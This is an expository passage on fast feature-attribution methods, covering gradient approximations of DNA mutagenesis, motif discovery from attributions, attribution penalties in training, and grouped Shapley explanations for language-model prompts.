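Carefully translating an attribution into domain terms can keep most of its information. In *NEURON* (2026), generated clinical narratives covered 94% of the total SHAP score and were rated 0.79 for making sense, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP values themselves. The narratives would still repeat any mistake in the SHAP values, including one caused by an unsuitable value function.

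Translating explanations into domain terms can also help people understand a model. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which general users found narratives based on SHAP more convincing than SHAP alone in 93% of cases. The users also tended to do much better on tests of their understanding, but they agreed with the model's decisions no more often than before.

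## Uses that depend on fast attributions

A doctor or loan officer usually needs an explanation of one prediction, but biologists who study how DNA controls genes may need hundreds of thousands of explanations, because they look for patterns that recur across the genome. They cannot find these patterns with a method that is too slow to explain that many sequences, however accurate each explanation is.

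### Estimating every mutation from one gradient

DNA is a string of four letters, A, C, G and T. Some stretches control how active nearby genes are. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short patterns of letters, or motifs, in these stretches. Neural networks can learn to predict from the letters alone how accessible a stretch of DNA is to these proteins. An attribution shows which letters matter for the prediction.

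The most common way to get such an attribution is in silico saturation mutagenesis, which changes each letter to each of the three others and reruns the model for each change. A sequence of 1,000 letters takes 3,000 runs. The review *Transformer models in genomics* notes that mutagenesis comes closest to what biologists mean by the effect of a mutation, but takes a lot of computation for whole genomes. KernelSHAP would need a similar number of runs for the same sequence, because its default setting uses 4,048 coalitions and each takes one run with a single baseline.

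Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, estimate all 3,000 changes from one gradient. The network receives each position as four numbers, with 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. Changing A to G lowers the number for A from 1 to 0 and raises the number for G from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the output is

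∂f/∂G − ∂f/∂A

If the derivatives for A, C, G and T at some position are 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and 0, changing A to G should change the output by −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives at every position.

To score the A, the method subtracts the average of the four derivatives from the derivative for A, which gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Gradient times input would give 0.5. The difference matters more when all four derivatives are 0.5. These derivatives imply that changing the letter would not affect the output, and the corrected score is 0, but gradient times input still gives 0.5.

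Sasse and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts accessibility in 81 types of mouse immune cell from 251 letters of DNA. On 9,158 sequences held out of training, the gradient estimates had an average correlation of 0.7 with full mutagenesis. They also trained the same network from different random starting points, and the mutagenesis results of two of these networks had an average correlation of 0.58. Using gradients to approximate mutagenesis therefore changed the explanation less than retraining the network did. A biologist with limited computing time may learn more from quick explanations of several networks than from a full mutagenesis of one.

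The table gives their running times for ten sequences.

| Sequence length | Full mutagenesis, seconds | Gradient estimate, seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 3.29 | 0.13 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 22.41 | 0.15 | 149 |
| 5,000 | 238.41 | 0.23 | 1,037 |
| 20,000 | 6,126.65 | 0.75 | 8,169 |

At these rates, mutagenesis would take about four days to process 150,000 sequences of 1,000 letters, and gradients would take 38 minutes. If each sequence had 20,000 letters, mutagenesis would take almost three years and gradients about three hours.

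The gradient method's advantage is smaller for a user who wants all 81 cell types. Each mutagenesis run returns predictions for every cell type, while the gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each. For a 251-letter sequence, that is 753 runs compared with 81 backward passes. In tests, an exact shortcut called Yuzu also made mutagenesis five to ten times faster, but it could not be run on sequences longer than 2,000 letters.

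### What the gradient estimate misses

The gradient estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line as one letter replaces another. The estimate's correlation with mutagenesis peaked at 0.85 during training, then fell to 0.71 by the time the network predicted best. Sasse and colleagues suggest that the network learned simple effects of single letters first and interactions between letters later, which would mean that the approximation worsened partly because the network improved.

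Full mutagenesis can also miss redundant motifs. Suppose a stretch of DNA has two copies of a motif, and either one is enough to keep the DNA accessible. Changing a letter in one copy has no effect while the other is intact, so mutagenesis and the gradient both give the two copies scores of zero. Shapley values give each copy half the credit, because they also include coalitions in which the other copy is absent. DeepSHAP, which compares the input with a baseline, can also detect redundant copies with only a few passes through the network.

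Other genomics studies differ on whether slower methods are worth the time. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* found that mutagenesis and GradCAM, a gradient method, mostly highlighted the same motifs, but mutagenesis showed them more sharply. *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* used a method that alters the input and reruns the model. The model predicts values at many positions along the DNA, and a gradient method would have had to combine these into a single number, losing detail about where the effects occur.

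Faster attribution lets a biologist explain more sequences, but it doesn't make an individual attribution better than one from full mutagenesis.

### From many attributions to a biological hypothesis

A single attribution can show that eight neighbouring DNA letters matter in one place, but not whether the same letters matter elsewhere. To find out, biologists use TF-MoDISco, which cuts out the high-scoring snippets from many attributions and groups similar ones into motifs. *ChromBPNet* applied it to all the accessible regions of five human cell lines and found 41 to 60 motifs for each.

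Grouping also reduces the effect of noise in each attribution, because random errors largely cancel out across many snippets. Errors that affect every snippet in the same way, such as a zero score for a motif with a backup, remain.

Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* to study weak motifs, which match a transcription factor's preferred letters poorly. A search for imperfect matches finds far too many, and most do nothing. The researchers trained a network to predict accessibility in mouse stem cells and used DeepSHAP to explain its predictions for 154,827 regions. Each input had 2,032 letters, so full mutagenesis would have taken about 944 million model runs.

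The attributions were much better than letter matching at finding working motifs. For one motif, laboratory measurements showed almost no specific binding at the 5,000 best letter matches that the attributions did not support.

They then used the network for virtual experiments. They measured each motif's effect in isolation by inserting it into 256 random sequences, and its effect in context by scrambling it in its natural position. For one type of motif, strong versions had about 35% more effect in context than in isolation, while weak versions had about a threefold increase. This suggested that weak motifs depend heavily on their neighbours.

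The researchers edited the DNA of living cells to test whether a motif's effect depends on the motifs near it. One region contained two identical copies of a motif, one close to several other motifs and one further away. Mutating the copy close to the other motifs reduced accessibility more than threefold, while mutating the distant copy reduced it only slightly. The network had correctly predicted which copy would have the larger effect, though the measured effects differed somewhat from its predictions.

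The attributions located the motifs, but the result also required virtual experiments, which suggested how the motifs interact, and gene editing, which showed that the difference exists in cells as well as in the network.

Attributions can also help biologists design laboratory tests. Dalal, McAnany and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model*, trained a network on 187,775 regions and found that two motifs seemed to work together. In a region that contained both, they mutated the two highest-scoring letters of each motif and measured how strongly the DNA activated a test gene. Mutating either motif greatly reduced the activity, and mutating both almost eliminated it. Together, the motifs produced more activity than the sum of their separate effects.

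*Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* compared a large DNA model's predictions with experiments that removed one transcription factor from cells. Only some of the predicted effects matched the experimental results, possibly because removing a protein changes much else in the cell. The study recommends using the method to suggest hypotheses and decide which motifs to test first.

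Biologists now also use motifs found this way as reference data. *JASPAR 2026*, a new release of a widely used motif database, includes such motifs for 240 human transcription factors. These motifs came from fast attributions and TF-MoDISco, and the curators checked them against independent laboratory evidence.

More speed would still help, because computing demands restrict some more detailed analyses to a few chosen regions, as Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*. But they warn that gradients can be unstable even when a network predicts well, and argue for feeding the results of targeted laboratory experiments back into the models.

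### Penalising attributions during training

Fast attributions also let developers use explanations to change a model during training. For example, if a network diagnoses disease from a hospital's watermark on X-rays, a developer can add a penalty to the training error for large attributions to the watermark, which pushes the network to rely on something else.

A simple example is the model w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 is a real sign of disease and x2 is the watermark. The correct output is x1, but x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Ordinary training that starts with both weights at zero ends with both at 1/2. At a hospital without the watermark, x2 is always 0, so a patient with x1 = 1 gets an output of 0.5 instead of 1.

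The gradient with respect to x2 is w2, so the developer can penalise its square:

training error + λ × w2²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The only weights that fit the data without incurring a penalty are 1 and 0. With these weights, the output is correct at both hospitals.

In a large network, the gradients change with every update, so the developer has to recompute them each time. Sasse and colleagues note that training already computes gradients for the network's weights, so computing them for its inputs takes little extra work. Penalising the input gradients also requires differentiating them with respect to the weights. Each round of differentiation multiplies the work by at most about five, so a penalised update takes at most about as much work as 25 model evaluations per example, compared with five for an ordinary update.

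Using KernelSHAP in the same way would be impractical. Training on 50,000 images for ten rounds requires 500,000 attributions. At the speeds measured on CIFAR-10 in the FastSHAP study, these would take about 7.6 hours with integrated gradients and 158 days with KernelSHAP, not counting the time needed to update the weights. An amortised explainer would not avoid this problem, because the model changes at every step.

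However, a penalty does not require a precise Shapley value at each update, because random errors can average out over training. A feature's marginal contribution in one random ordering, with one random background row, is a very noisy but unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. Multiplying two independent estimates gives an unbiased estimate of the squared Shapley value, and takes four model evaluations. This could work for a penalty on a few known features, such as a watermark treated as a single feature, although the noise might slow training.

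A small gradient also doesn't prove that the network ignores the watermark. Training could reduce the penalty by making the network's output nearly constant under small changes to the training images, even if removing the watermark would still change the output. The developer therefore needs to test the trained network on images without the watermark.

Making a model simpler to explain can also make it less accurate. Sasse and colleagues trained a network with a penalty on large weights rather than on attributions. The penalty raised the correlation between gradient estimates and mutagenesis from 0.70 to 0.82, but the network's predictions got worse. They suggest that it removed rare interactions that the predictions depended on.

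Fast attribution methods make attribution penalties practical. These penalties use explanations to change the model, so nobody has to read the 500,000 attributions.

### Grouping the words of a prompt

Shapley values are slow to compute for language models because each coalition requires the model to process a new version of the prompt and often to write a new response. A prompt of 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads, has 2²⁰⁰ coalitions. By default, KernelSHAP would sample 2,448 of them. If each response takes one second and the requests run one at a time, one explanation takes about 41 minutes.

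*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by grouping tokens into larger features. Its method, FeatureSHAP, uses a language model to split a written request into parts such as the main task and each requirement, and a parser to split program code into statements. It then removes different combinations of features and measures how much the response of the model being explained changes. Grouping 200 tokens into eight features leaves the reader with eight scores instead of 200 and requires only 256 coalitions, which would take about four minutes at one second each.

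Grouping features reduces computation but also changes what the Shapley values measure, so a grouped explanation is not simply a faster version of the original. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. If x1 and x2 form a group, the group and x3 get 1/2 each, although the separate values of x1 and x2 add up to 2/3.

To test FeatureSHAP, the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt and kept only the cases in which the response was identical. A good method should give that sentence a score near zero. Across four models and two tasks (writing code and summarising it), FeatureSHAP's average score for the irrelevant sentences ranged from 0.010 to 0.049, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scores that add up to 1.

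A harder version of the test inserted text from another prompt in the same data set. Here the researchers also asked GPT-5-mini to guess the scores, which takes a single request. FeatureSHAP gave the irrelevant text the lower average score in five of the eight comparisons, and GPT-5-mini did so in three. GPT-5-mini may have scored the text low only because it noticed that the text was out of place, which isn't evidence of what the other model used. But the test also provides little evidence of how well FeatureSHAP ranks the parts of a prompt that do matter.

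In a survey, 37 people, mostly students, rated six explanations, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. Participants could judge faithfulness only by whether the highlighted parts matched what they thought was important. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the others.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose which groups of words to score. In its example, a model advises a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences showed roughly where the reason was. When the user separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", the new scores showed that the model had used the right facts, and the explanation's result on an automatic test rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

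This back-and-forth works only if each explanation arrives quickly, so CafGa limits the number of samples to fit a chosen waiting time. It also collects ten model responses per sample to estimate how often the model gives a certain answer. If the true probability is 50%, ten responses give a standard error of 16 percentage points, so explanations produced in a short time can be noisy. Even so, four experts preferred explanations with user-made groups to those from two automatic methods 64% of the time. The choice of groups made the explanations more useful, and speed helped by letting people refine their questions.

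Gradients are faster to compute when the model's weights are available. One backward pass scores all 200 tokens, and it took less than a second per film review in the earlier language-model timings. A user can then add up the scores within each group without running the model again. But a gradient explains a single number, such as the probability of a certain answer, while FeatureSHAP compares whole responses and works on models whose weights are private. Three of the four models in the FeatureSHAP study have public weights, but the researchers did not test gradients on them, so it is unclear whether FeatureSHAP's extra responses produce a better explanation.
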